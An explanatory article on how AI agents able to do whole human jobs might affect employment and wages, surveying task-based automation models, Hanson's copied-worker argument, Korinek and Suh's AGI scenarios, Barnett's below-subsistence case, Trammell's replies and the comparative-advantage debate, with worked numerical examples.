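# Digital workers: would AI agents that match human abilities replace people, and what would happen to wages?

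## What a digital worker is and how economists model automation

A digital worker is an AI agent, or a robot that such an agent controls, that does a person's job from start to finish. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. If digital workers matched people's abilities and cost less than a salary, firms would have a reason to replace employees with them. Economists disagree about what would then happen to jobs and pay. Some expect wages to collapse, while others expect them to keep rising as machines do most of the work. Most of these economists start from the task-based model of automation, in which an economy's output comes from many tasks, each done by either people or machines.

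The phrase "digital workers" has no settled meaning. Brynjolfsson (2026), an economist who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, used it in *TIME* magazine for fleets of agents that design products, write code, run experiments and devise marketing campaigns. An agent can be good at several of these tasks without being able to do a whole job. In a stricter sense, a digital worker is an agent that can do all of a job, which excludes software that helps an employee with part of the work, even a large part.

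The difference matters for pay, as Ide and Talamàs (2023) show in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* with a model of office work. In the model, people have the same amount of time but different amounts of knowledge. Less knowledgeable people take on problems, such as a customer's complaint or a contract to draft, and pass the ones they can't solve to more knowledgeable colleagues, who spend time helping. Firms turn compute, the computing capacity available to run AI systems, into AI agents that all have the same fixed level of knowledge.

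In Ide and Talamàs's model, an agent that can only advise, a "co-pilot", mostly benefits the least knowledgeable people because it answers their hard questions. An autonomous agent can also take on problems itself, and most of its benefits go to the most knowledgeable people, who can hand it their routine work. If the autonomous agent knows only as much as a junior employee, it harms the least knowledgeable people, because it competes with them and draws the best human advisers away to support the AI's work instead of theirs. Total output is still higher with autonomous agents than with co-pilots. The model assumes that compute is plentiful compared with human time, so these results apply when firms can already run agents in large numbers.

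### How digital workers differ from earlier machines

A welding robot or a payroll program follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, so a firm that wants something else done needs another machine or a person. Ide and Talamàs distinguish AI from this earlier automation by tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from practice and cannot fully put into words. Earlier robots and office software had none, but AI systems acquire something like it by learning from examples. One general model can also adapt to many kinds of work with little extra training, so when a firm invents a new task, a machine that can do it may already exist.

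Firms can also copy a digital worker. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) contrasts human workers, who do one task at a time and cannot be replicated, with agents, which are fast and cheap. *AI and the Economy* (2026) uses the term "synthetic labor" for AI that firms own like capital but that does the work of employees, without fatigue and in many places at once.

*Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper by Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), gives an example with six human coders and demand for far more code than they can write. Each coder earns 1.49, about six times the 0.25 she would get by staying out of production, and the premium exists only because coders are scarce. If an agent matches an expert's skills and firms can copy it for the price of compute, the expert has to compete with the copies and those skills no longer earn a scarcity premium.

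Imas and colleagues add that past machines had to operate inside firms run by people, while agents could in principle coordinate with one another and form their own firms. Today's agents are still fairly poor at coordinating, which Imas and colleagues offer as one reason fast progress in AI has so far changed the economy little.

### What sets a wage, and what a wage leaves out

Suppose a bakery with four bakers is considering hiring a fifth, who would add bread worth 150 dollars a day after the cost of flour. If the going wage is 120 dollars, the bakery gains by hiring. So do its rivals, and their competition for bakers pushes the wage up. If the going wage is 180 dollars, the bakery does better with four. Competition therefore drives pay towards the value of what one more worker adds, which economists call the marginal product of labour. Real employers sometimes have the power to pay less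 than that, and some workers bargain for more. The basic model in Restrepo's *Automation* (2023), a review of the task-based literature, leaves out both complications.

A worker's marginal product depends on who and what she works with as well as on her skill. When Imas and colleagues add six writers to their six coders, mixed teams form and each coder's wage rises from 1.49 to 4.13, though the coders' skills haven't changed. Adding a machine to a firm can raise a worker's wage in the same way, but it can also lower it if the machine does the same work she does.

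The labour share is the part of national income that goes to pay. The average wage equals the labour share times income per worker, so wages can rise while the labour share falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 per worker and the labour share is 60 per cent, so the average worker earns 60. If automation doubles output per worker while the labour share drops to 40 per cent, the average worker earns 80.

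Automation can move wages and employment in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson (2026) point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that automating an occupation's simple tasks leaves the harder ones, which fewer people can do, so pay rises while the number of workers shrinks. When the expert tasks are automated, more people can do what is left, so more workers enter the occupation and push wages down, even though the technology has made the work more productive.

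Figures from single firms can be misleading too. Most studies that Restrepo reviews find that firms that automate pay out a smaller share of their income as wages, and many find that these firms sell more and employ more people than their competitors. That growth is weak evidence about total employment, because a firm with lower costs takes customers from firms that have not automated.

### Tasks, and who does them

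Making a car involves many tasks, including design, purchasing, welding and assembly. The task-based model assigns each task to the workers or machines that can do it most cheaply. *Tasks at Work* (2026), a recent restatement of the framework, gives the example of assembly, which can be done by craft workers, less skilled workers, people working alongside computerised equipment, or robots.

A clerk who earns 20 dollars an hour and processes ten invoices an hour costs the firm 2 dollars an invoice. If software can process an invoice for 50 cents, the firm automates the task. Where clerks earn 4 dollars an hour, an invoice costs 40 cents by hand, so the firm keeps the clerks even though the same software is available. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, models economic growth driven by inventions of this kind, which save labour but require more capital. In the model,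 only countries with high productivity adopt them, and adoption widens the productivity gap between those countries and the rest.

The price of the software is only part of its cost. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) adds the risks of unreliable work, legal trouble and damage to the firm's reputation to an agent's price, and the risks of mistakes, absence and turnover to a person's. A firm that minimises its costs switches only if the agent is cheaper once these risks are included. If the software gets one invoice in a hundred wrong and each error costs 200 dollars to fix, errors add an average of 2 dollars per invoice, which makes a careful clerk cheaper again.

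When a machine takes over a task, it affects everyone's pay in two ways. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when machines do tasks that people did. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour in the remaining tasks when automation makes the economy richer. For example, cheaper invoicing lowers costs, and the money saved is spent on other things that people make. The displacement effect is the same whether the machine is slightly or vastly cheaper than the worker, but the productivity effect grows with the savings. Restrepo and his frequent co-author Daron Acemoglu call inventions that replace people but save almost nothing "so-so" technologies.

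An invented economy shows how the balance between these forces can tip. It has 100 workers and ten tasks. Output Y is ten times the geometric mean of the amounts done of each task,

Y = 10 × (y₁ × y₂ × … × y₁₀)^(1/10),

a formula under which each task always earns a tenth of total income, whoever does it. The economy also has 100 machines. Each can do as much as one worker, but only at tasks that engineers have learned to automate, so at first the machines stand idle. The wage adjusts until all 100 people have work.

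| Tasks that machines do | Machines | Workers at each remaining task | Output | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (idle) | 10 | 100 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 100 | 12.5 | 165 | 80% | 1.32 |
| 5 | 100 | 20 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 400 | 20 | 400 | 50% | 2.00 |

When machines take the first two tasks, the 20 people who did them move to the other eight. Labour's share of income drops to 80 per cent, but output rises by 65 per cent, from 100 to 165, because 50 machines now work at each automated task where ten people used to. The wage is 80 per cent of 165 divided among 100 people, or 1.32 each. Then machines take three more tasks. Labour's share drops to 50 per cent, while output grows by only 21 per cent because the same 100 machines are now spread over five tasks. The wage goes back to 1.00, a pay cut of about a quarter for anyone who started work when machines already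 did two tasks.

The bottom row of the table changes only the number of machines. With 400 machines, output and the wage both double, though labour's share stays at a half. So in this economy the third row reflects a shortage of machines as much as an excess of automation, and whether pay suffers depends on how fast firms can build more. Restrepo's review assumes that firms can always build more at a constant cost, which is more favourable to wages than a fixed stock of machines. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) allows for a delay, since compute may earn very high returns at first and enough of it may take a long time to accumulate. In that paper's model, as in the table, early automation raises wages and later automation lowers them.

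The creation of new tasks can raise labour's share. If two of the five tasks that machines do in the invented economy were replaced by two new tasks that only people could do, labour's share would rise from 50 to 70 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo added task creation to the task-based model in 2018. They argued, in Ide and Talamàs's summary, that automation lowers wages. On this view, cheaper labour then encourages the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage, which partly offsets the effects of automation.

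*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) illustrates how much new tasks matter in the long run. Labour's share of income dips while AI spreads, then settles at about 40 per cent if no new tasks appear and at about 60 per cent if new tasks balance automation. Output ends up somewhat lower in the second case, because households that live on wages spend more of their income than owners of capital do, so the economy saves less. The simulation uses illustrative values, and the gap between the two shares is more reliable than either figure.

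### Complements and substitutes

In the ten-task economy, each task earns a tenth of income however cheap it becomes, but the shares of real tasks may change. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of their quantities divided by the percentage change in the ratio of their prices. When it equals one, as in the example, the share of spending on each input stays the same when prices change.

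Cars and tyres have an elasticity of substitution below one, so economists call them complements. If the price of tyres halves, drivers still need four per car and only replace worn ones a little sooner, so tyres make up a smaller share of the cost of motoring. Butter and margarine are substitutes, with an elasticity above one. If the price of margarine halves, so many households switch to it that its share of grocery spending rises.

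In Restrepo's version of the model, a machine and a worker are perfect substitutes within any narrow task, as a welding robot and a welder are. How easily one task can substitute for another, called the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is an open question. If this elasticity is below one, automated tasks become cheaper and make up a smaller share of total cost, leaving a larger share for the tasks people still do. If it is above one, buyers shift towards whatever machines make cheaply, and labour's share falls further.

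In *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026) argue that the effect of cheaper AI on workers depends on this number. They simulate a typical Latin American economy, where about half of all workers have informal jobs, and cut the price of imported AI by 1 per cent. If AI and formal workers are complements, formal employment and wages rise. If they are substitutes, demand for formal workers falls and more of them move into informal work.

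Restrepo's algebra gives a more qualified answer. For a firm that automates a small set of tasks and has one type of worker, the percentage change in its labour share is approximately

−d + (1 − λ) × s × d × π,

where d is the percentage of the workers' tasks that machines take, s is the labour share beforehand, π is the proportional cost saving on each of those tasks, and λ is the elasticity between tasks. Put in d = 10 per cent, s = 0.6 and π = 0.3. With λ at 0.5 the labour share falls by 9.1 per cent, and with λ at 1.5 it falls by 10.9 per cent. Moving from complements to substitutes hardly alters the result, because the first term, the displacement, swamps the second.

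The two papers model different changes, so they conflict less than they appear to. Montes-Rojas and colleagues model AI becoming cheaper at what it already does, in which case the outcome depends on the elasticity. Restrepo models machines gaining new abilities, which lowers the firm's labour share whether the elasticity is above or below one. AI progress involves both changes at once. Restrepo adds that it is harder to determine whether the labour share rises or falls across the whole economy, because automation also changes the general level of wages and moves business between firms.

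### Two centuries of automation

Threshing machines replaced farm labourers, and spinning and weaving machines replaced skilled artisans, yet wages in the industrial countries are now many times what they were in 1800. The task-based model explains this fairly easily. Machines made food and cloth cheaper, so people had money to spend on other things, which took human work to make. Much of that work was new. Montes-Rojas and colleagues cite a study by David Autor and co-authors, which traced eight decades of American job titles and found that most people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

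The long rise in wages is an average over many decades and many people, some of whom never recovered what they lost to automation. Restrepo observes that over roughly the past 40 years, labour's share of American income has declined, above all in manufacturing and retail, and pay for workers without college degrees has stagnated. Restrepo presents automation as one explanation. Acemoglu and Restrepo measured the effect of industrial robots more directly, estimating in 2020 that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages in American local labour markets by 0.42 per cent and the employed share of the population by 0.2 percentage points. Some economists conclude that inventors could aim to create new tasks for workers instead of replacing them, and that governments could push inventors to do so.

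Each of these earlier machines could do only a narrow range of tasks. Tractors displaced farmhands, who went to work in factories and offices where a tractor was no use. A digital worker could follow them into those jobs. If AI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do every task that people can do, compute could perform all economically valuable work, as *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) puts it. In the ten-task economy, machines able to do all ten tasks would hold the wage at 1.00 whether there were 100 of them or 400, because one more worker would add exactly what one more machine adds. New tasks did much to help people's pay recover after each earlier wave of machines. Could they do so again if machines could do the new tasks too?

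## The view that wages collapse once machines can do every task

If machines could do both new and old tasks, anyone looking for work would compete with every machine investors chose to build. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) analyzed how this would affect wages. He imagined "uploads", computer simulations of particular human brains that would be accurate enough to act and work as the original people would, but could also copy themselves.

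### Pay in a world of copied workers

Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. An investor offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have all her skills but none of her possessions, and it would owe the investor for its new brain and body. If she thinks the copy would still find life worth living, she accepts, and she will keep accepting such offers as long as lawyers' pay stays above her minimum. Copies of a few uploads who reason this way are enough to push pay for contract work down towards the lowest wage that any competent upload will take. Many of the old lawyers lose their jobs, and a large share of those still working are copies of the same woman. In a trade that no upload knows yet, investors can pay an upload to learn it and then copy that upload.

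Uploads who will work for very little make more copies of themselves than uploads who hold out for better terms, so after enough copying they fill most jobs. Pay then settles near subsistence, which for an upload is little more than the cost of hardware and energy. The argument is shorter for AI agents, because an agent's owner gains from hiring it out at any price above the cost of running it.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson's later book about the same future, most workers are copies that exist only long enough to finish a short task, and they earn close to subsistence. Ordinary people live comfortably on the margins. In a passage quoted on the economics website Econlib, Hanson assumes that society will mostly fail to stop machines from ending people's ability to earn wages. People would therefore need property to live comfortably, and in 1994 Hanson was already advising readers to spread their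 savings across shares and real estate in case their wages fell.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from 2001, replaced the copied brains with any machine that can do human work, and put it into a standard model of economic growth. While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, and wages rise with output per person. Computers keep getting cheaper, though, and at some price a machine worker becomes a sensible investment. From then on a person can earn no more than the rent on a machine that does the same job. In Hanson's model that rent is

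yearly rent = price of the machine × (interest rate + yearly rate at which computer prices fall),

because the owner has to recover both the interest on the money and the machine's loss of value.

Suppose a machine worker costs 100,000 dollars, the interest rate is 5 per cent, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of about 35 per cent a year. The machine's rent is about 40,000 dollars a year, and so is the wage. Two years later the machine costs 50,000 dollars and the wage is 20,000. After ten years the wage is about 1,250 dollars a year. Meanwhile, with parameter values that Hanson calls conservative, economic growth rises from 4.3 per cent a year to 45 per cent, partly because firms can expand the machine workforce as fast as they want. The fall in pay depends on interest rates staying fairly steady. If they rose very fast, rents and wages would rise too.

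Hanson also tried a more gradual version in which machines take over jobs one by one, starting where people's advantage is smallest. Each machine makes the remaining human jobs more valuable, so wages can climb for a long time before any fall. Wages eventually drop almost as fast as computer prices if people's advantage over machines has an upper limit, but they can rise for good if that advantage grows quickly enough from one job to the next.

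### When labour stops being scarce

The difficulty of the last tasks is also central to *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. They break work into pieces much smaller than the duties in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing a slide, understanding a student's question and noticing from students' faces who is lost. Korinek and Suh rank these small tasks by how much compute a machine needs for them. The order is often surprising, because a machine can add two numbers in a single operation but needs a great many to walk over uneven ground. As computing improves, machines become able to do tasks that need more compute.

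This way of dividing work suggests that new jobs would not keep wages from collapsing. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, was new a few years ago, but it consists of defining a goal, writing it down, reading the reply and deciding whether to try again, all of which people could already do. If every new job combines old abilities in a new way, then machines that have all those abilities can do the new jobs too.

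In the model, machines can do a share Φ of all tasks, and in any of these a unit of capital does as much as a unit of labour. Only people can do the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one, so the tasks are complements. As long as labour is scarce, output is

Y = A × [Φ^(1/σ) × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − Φ)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is the amount of capital, L the amount of labour and A the general level of technology. The wage is labour's marginal product.

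Capital spreads evenly over the automated tasks, which puts K/Φ on each one. Labour spreads over the others, which puts L/(1 − Φ) on each. While there is more capital on each automated task than labour on each remaining one, human work is the bottleneck and an extra worker is worth more than an extra machine. The advantage disappears when the two amounts are equal, which happens at

Φ = (K/L) / (1 + K/L).

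With ten units of capital per worker, the threshold is ten elevenths of tasks, or 91 per cent. Beyond that point, firms put some people on tasks that machines can also do, and output is A × (K + L). The wage is then A, regardless of how much capital there is.

The elasticity does not appear in the threshold. Even if tasks are very poor substitutes for one another, labour stops being scarce at the same point. A low elasticity does make the fall steeper, as Korinek and Suh show with an example in which K is 10, L is 1 and σ is 0.2. Setting A to 1, their formula gives these values:

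| Share of tasks machines can do | Capital on each automated task | Labour on each remaining task | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 5 | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 83% | 12 | 5.9 | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| 88% | 11.4 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 3.4 |
| 91% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1.0 |

When 50 per cent of tasks are automated, machine work is plentiful and human work is scarce, so output can barely exceed what people get done, and workers receive almost all of the income. Further automation raises their pay at first, because they can concentrate on fewer tasks and ease the shortage. By 83 per cent, the shortage has eased so much that each newly automated task lowers pay by crowding workers into the few tasks left. The wage then falls by 85 per cent as machines take over the next 8 per cent of tasks. It reaches 1.0, the same as in an economy with no machines, and stays there as the remaining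 9 per cent are automated.

Pay in this economy almost triples between 50 and 80 per cent, so anyone watching it would have little reason to worry. Because the model produces a long rise before the collapse, two centuries of rising wages are weak evidence against a collapse, though they are not evidence for one either.

### The race between automation and capital

The example keeps the stock of machines fixed, but in practice automation makes machines more profitable, which encourages people to build more. With a hundred units of capital per worker instead of ten, labour stays scarce until machines can do 99 per cent of tasks. Korinek and Suh describe a race in which automation pushes the economy towards the threshold and investment pushes the threshold further away. Investment can keep labour scarce only while there are some tasks machines can't do, since no amount of capital moves the threshold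 to 100 per cent. If machines can do everything, the wage equals A however much people save.

According to the current abstract of Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, wages may rise forever if automation proceeds "sufficiently slowly". When there is always a tail of harder tasks, the long-run effect on wages depends on the share of remaining tasks automated each year, with thresholds at 9 and 18 per cent for the values used in the paper's simulations. Below 9 per cent, faster automation makes wages grow faster; at 1 per cent a year, for example, they grow by 2 per cent. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth because there is too little capital to keep up. Above 18 per cent, labour stops being scarce and the wage is stuck at A.

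The four simulations start from the same economy, in which machines do 61 per cent of tasks and workers receive 66 per cent of income. The wage, calculated from the formula, is about 1.4 at the start and would be 0.5 after a collapse.

In the business-as-usual run, machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2 per cent a year and pay rises nearly as fast, much as in rich countries over the past century. Two other runs are based on a 2023 estimate by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. If machines can do every task after 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes 5 years, wages collapse after about three. In both cases output then grows by 18 per cent a year while pay stays at 0.5.

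In the fourth run, a long tail of tasks remains after a burst of automation because machines cannot take them over, perhaps because of law or custom. Wages collapse here too, because machines become able to do many tasks before enough capital has accumulated. But investment catches up, and around the ninth year labour becomes scarce again and wages begin to recover. Wages can therefore collapse without AGI, and the collapse need not be permanent.

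These runs assume that capital can move freely between tasks, but some equipment, such as a loom, can't run a language model. Korinek and Suh separately examine the period when firms are still building enough compute for newly automatable tasks. At first, each new unit of compute replaces people in those tasks, and wages fall as the stock grows. Once machines have taken over all of those tasks, more compute raises wages. Pay could therefore fall for a time before reaching a higher level.

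Korinek and Suh also calculate what a government that cared only about wage growth would do in the 20-year case. It would leave automation alone for the first 14 years, then slow it to a pace that investment could match. Wages would keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The country would give up little output at first, but eventually almost everything it could have produced.

The size of the wage collapse in the simulations depends heavily on the simplifying assumption that A, the general level of technology, never improves. Korinek and Suh find that if AI automates research as well as production, technology can advance at an accelerating rate. Wages then rise rapidly too, because they never fall below A, but labour's share of income still shrinks.

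### Pay below the cost of food

Matthew Barnett, writing in 2025 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argues that pay could fall further still, to less than a person needs to survive. Korinek and Suh treat the machines as capital, but Barnett treats digital workers as an addition to the labour force. He begins with a common formula for output,

Y = A × L^a × K^b,

where L now includes digital workers and K is physical capital such as factories and roads. The exponents a and b are positive and add up to at most one. The marginal product of labour again sets the wage:

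wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b.

Because a is below one, the wage falls when only L grows. With typical textbook values of two thirds for a and one third for b, the wage halves if digital workers multiply the labour force by eight while physical capital stays the same. If they multiply it by a thousand, the wage falls to a tenth of its original level.

Barnett thinks such a gap is plausible because the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge project requiring years of planning and permits. He admits that this version of the argument is imprecise, since AI could speed up construction as well as research. In the formula, if capital also grows eightfold, wages return to their original level.

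His longer-term argument concerns what economists call fixed factors, inputs such as land that investment cannot increase. He adds land, W, to the formula:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1.

When the supply of land is fixed, pay falls even if labour and capital grow in step, because each worker and machine has less land to work with. Something similar happened for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, when populations grew faster than farming improved and most people stayed close to subsistence. If pay fell too low, people starved, labour became scarcer and pay recovered. Digital workers need energy instead of food, and perhaps much less of it than a human body, so they could keep working and multiplying at pay that no person could live on. Computers and power plants can also take up land that would otherwise grow crops. In Barnett's illustration, the demand for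 computing drives up the price of land until some people can no longer earn enough to eat.

Innovation could delay the collapse in wages. A larger population of researchers, human or artificial, produces more ideas, and better technology raises productivity (A) and with it the wage. Barnett thinks this could keep pay stable or rising for many years after AGI is in wide use. He doubts that it can last, because physics limits how productive anything can become. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, scarce land and energy start to lower wages more than new technology raises them.

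Barnett estimates a roughly 1 in 3 chance that wages will crash below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. These are guesses informed by his argument, not results of his equations. They make some allowance for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to trust AI with management. He considers the first figure rather low. He doesn't expect mass starvation, because people could live on investments, welfare and charity. He accepts that comparative advantage would leave people with something to do, but he doesn't think it guarantees a living wage.

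Korinek and Suh reach a similar result by adding minerals to their own model. If minerals account for 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual case, and labour stops being scarce after 25. Scarce minerals lower the return on new machines until investors stop adding to the stock, and automation then outpaces capital accumulation however long the tail of difficult tasks is. The wage settles at the lowest return that savers will accept, which is 0.14 with the discount and depreciation rates used in the other simulations, compared with a wage of 0.5 without minerals.

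### How much crowding would there be?

One argument that wages would collapse is that no one would pay a person a decent wage if a robot could do the same work for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, thinks this argument is incomplete, because if a kilowatt-hour could produce as much as an hour of human work, electricity would be very valuable and power plant owners would charge accordingly. An hour of human work would still produce as much as before, so pay would fall only if the robots also left less land, energy or equipment for each worker.

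In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If newcomers have the same mix of skills as the existing population, and investors build enough new equipment for everyone, wages end up where they started. This holds when doubling both workers and equipment doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale. With decreasing returns, doubling both less than doubles output, and extra workers lower everyone's pay.

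Trammell sorts the possibilities by returns to scale and by how closely machines can substitute for people. In doing so, he assumes that capital becomes very plentiful, that it is all of one kind, and that the technology that makes workers more productive does not change.

| | Machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people | Machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing returns to scale | Wages could go either way | Wages fall |
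| Constant returns to scale | Wages rise | Wages could go either way |
| Increasing returns to scale | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Only one cell of the six has a definite fall. Barnett's long-run forecast belongs there, since he assumes both perfect substitutes and scarce land.

How fast wages would fall depends on how important the scarce resources are. Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income today and that this share is not noticeably growing. In Barnett's formula that makes c about 0.05, so if labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, the wage drops by 29 per cent. A 41 per cent improvement in technology would cancel the loss, and it is hard to imagine an economy growing a thousandfold without at least that much improvement. Even a millionfold increase in labour and capital would only halve the wage.

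The effect would be weaker still if machines were imperfect substitutes for people. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which technical progress improves only machines. If resources account for 5 per cent of income, their condition implies that wages still rise unless the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 20, a level at which machines can replace people almost perfectly.

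These calculations support Trammell's side in the near term but are weaker evidence about the distant future that Barnett has in mind. His formula assumes that land's share of income is fixed. If nothing can replace land or energy, their share rises towards the whole of income as machines multiply, and the drag on wages grows with it. Trammell defends constant returns only as an approximation for economies not too different from today's. Energy is probably the resource that matters most, and its limit seems far off, because humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface.

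In the comments under Trammell's article, Barnett wrote that Trammell's conditions for falling wages were almost exactly the ones he himself had given, and that the two seemed to agree. Another reader objected that their articles left opposite impressions. Barnett answered that he considers the conditions fairly plausible, while Trammell either thinks them less likely or had chosen not to judge. Trammell replied that he might on balance be the more pessimistic of the two, because wages could also fall in a way that Barnett had not stressed.

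That danger arises when there is more than one kind of capital. For example, an investor might choose between a tractor for a farmhand and a robot that farms alone. If robots improve quickly, investors buy robots, and the farmhand ends up with older and fewer tools. Wages can then fall towards zero even if land is unlimited and people and machines are far from perfect substitutes. To prevent this, the technology that people work with has to improve fast enough to make up for the lost equipment. In Trammell and Korinek's version, if a third of the income in the sector that employs people goes to capital, that sector's technology must improve more than half as fast as the robots. Nobody knows whether it would. Trammell notes that people with economics training often miss this possibility, while people without it tend to forget about returns to scale.

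Trammell also disputes how low the wage ends up in Korinek and Suh's simulations. Their model fits today's economy, but models with a different wage after full automation would fit it too. He reports that Korinek agreed in discussion that nothing in particular justifies Korinek and Suh's choice. In their later review, Trammell and Korinek call the early rise in wages robust and say that the eventual fall depends on exactly how the transition unfolds.

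Firms do not put people on tasks that machines already do more cheaply, so we cannot tell from today's data how much people would produce at those tasks. Korinek and Suh assume that a worker would do as much as one unit of capital. If a worker could instead do as much as four units at the tasks machines now perform, the starting economy would look exactly the same, with a wage of 1.4, but the wage after full automation would be about 2 instead of 0.5.

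## The view that comparative advantage keeps people in well-paid work

The best-known optimistic argument depends on what a person could earn doing work that machines also do. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, made it in March 2024 in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He accepts the pessimists' premise that AI may one day do every job better than any person, but still thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that most people will have well-paid jobs, many of them much like today's.

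The argument rests on comparative advantage, the ability to do a task at a lower opportunity cost than someone else. Opportunity cost is the value of a resource's best alternative use. Smith's first example, which goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, is a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary. He hires a secretary anyway, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent making deals. The secretary is worse at both jobs but still earns a living because the investor's time is limited.

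AI is limited by compute, as the investor is limited by time. However fast firms build data centres, the world has a finite amount of compute at any moment, and human brains and muscles use none of it. Smith supposes that one unit of compute could produce 1,000 dollars of value by giving an hour's medical appointment, or 2,000 dollars by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor's appointment produces 200 dollars. The AI appointment produces five times as much value as the human one, but it uses compute that could have produced twice as much in engineering. With the compute in engineering and the doctor in the clinic, the two produce 2,200 dollars. If they swapped jobs, they would produce less than 1,200 dollars, because Smith assumes that the doctor would produce less in any other job.

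Smith expects this work could pay well in a very rich society. If income per person reached $10 million, people would happily spend $300 on a haircut or $2,000 on a doctor's appointment. Some readers objected that he had underestimated how cheap compute would get. He replied that the argument holds at any level of abundance, because a richer society demands more from AI, which raises the opportunity cost of using AI for low-value work.

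### When compute reaches the second-best use

In Smith's example, engineering absorbs all the compute. If firms build more, each additional unit adds less value, because firms do the most valuable engineering first. Once the last unit adds only 1,000 dollars, its owner can earn as much by renting it to a clinic, and patients can choose between an AI appointment and a human one. The human appointment is worth a fifth as much, so no patient will pay more for it than a fifth of the price of an AI appointment.

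| Value of the last unit of compute in engineering | Where compute goes | Price of an AI appointment | Most a human doctor can charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | Engineering only | None on offer | $200 |
| $1,000 | Engineering and some appointments | $1,000 | $200 |
| $500 | Both | $500 | $100 |
| $100 | Both | $100 | $20 |

The human doctor keeps her comparative advantage and has work in every row, but her pay changes. The same arithmetic applies to Smith's 2,000-dollar appointment. A patient who would pay 2,000 dollars to see the human should pay up to 10,000 for the AI, so the human keeps the patient at that price only while a unit of compute earns at least 10,000 dollars elsewhere. This would change if patients preferred a human for her own sake, but that is a separate argument about taste.

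In Restrepo's model in *We Won't be Missed*, the value of a unit of compute falls at first and then levels off above zero, whereas the price of compute keeps falling in the table and keeps rising in Smith's account. Once AI can do every kind of work that growth depends on, extra compute can spread across all of it in balanced proportions, so doubling the compute eventually about doubles output and each unit adds as much as the one before. Smith is therefore right that the opportunity cost of AI does not vanish. But it can rise without limit only if something besides the quantity of compute improves, such as the technology that turns compute into useful output.

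Restrepo also explains why AI and people don't divide up the work, with AI doing engineering and people doing medicine. In the textbook version of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo devised to explain trade, two countries make two goods and each seems to specialise in one. Restrepo points out that the theory requires only one of them to specialise. If an island trades with a continent, the island can put everyone to work on wine and still not meet the continent's demand. The continent makes both wine and cloth, and its own production costs set the price at which the two goods exchange.

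If people supplied all the medicine in an economy with AGI and compute supplied all the engineering, engineering would expand every year while the number of medical appointments stayed fixed. Appointments would become so valuable that owners of compute would use it for medicine too. In Restrepo's model, people can keep a kind of work entirely to themselves only if the economy can grow without it.

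The island does gain from the trade. Suppose a person can do a twentieth of the engineering that a unit of compute does. If she works as a doctor instead and trades, she can buy a fifth of a unit's worth of engineering, four times what she could have done herself. Her pay keeps its value in things that compute can make, however cheap they become, but it buys less of things that compute cannot easily make more of, such as land.

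### Some work, but at what pay?

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett doubts that comparative advantage guarantees people a living wage. The principle shows that two parties produce more by specialising and trading than by working separately, but not that each will earn enough to buy food. Barnett observes that anyone can have a job if they accept a low enough wage.

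Defenders of the argument do not really dispute this. Econlib's May 2026 article *AI and comparative advantage* draws the same contrast between people limited by time and AI limited by compute, and says that the floor under wages drops as compute gets cheaper. Its optimistic conclusion depends on physical limits on chips and growing demand for compute, which are claims about the future supply of compute and don't follow from comparative advantage. Smith himself points readers to Korinek and Suh's model and accepts that wages collapse in it, though not completely.

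Within days of Smith's post, the blogger Steve Newman raised different objections in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*. He argues that AI would often work better as well as faster, and that most jobs use up something valuable besides the worker's time. Few patients would choose a human surgeon with a lower success rate, and few firms would have a person drive a delivery van if AI drove more safely. Dealing with people also takes effort. An AI might finish a job in less time than a customer would need just to explain it to a person, not counting the time to find that person and agree on a price.

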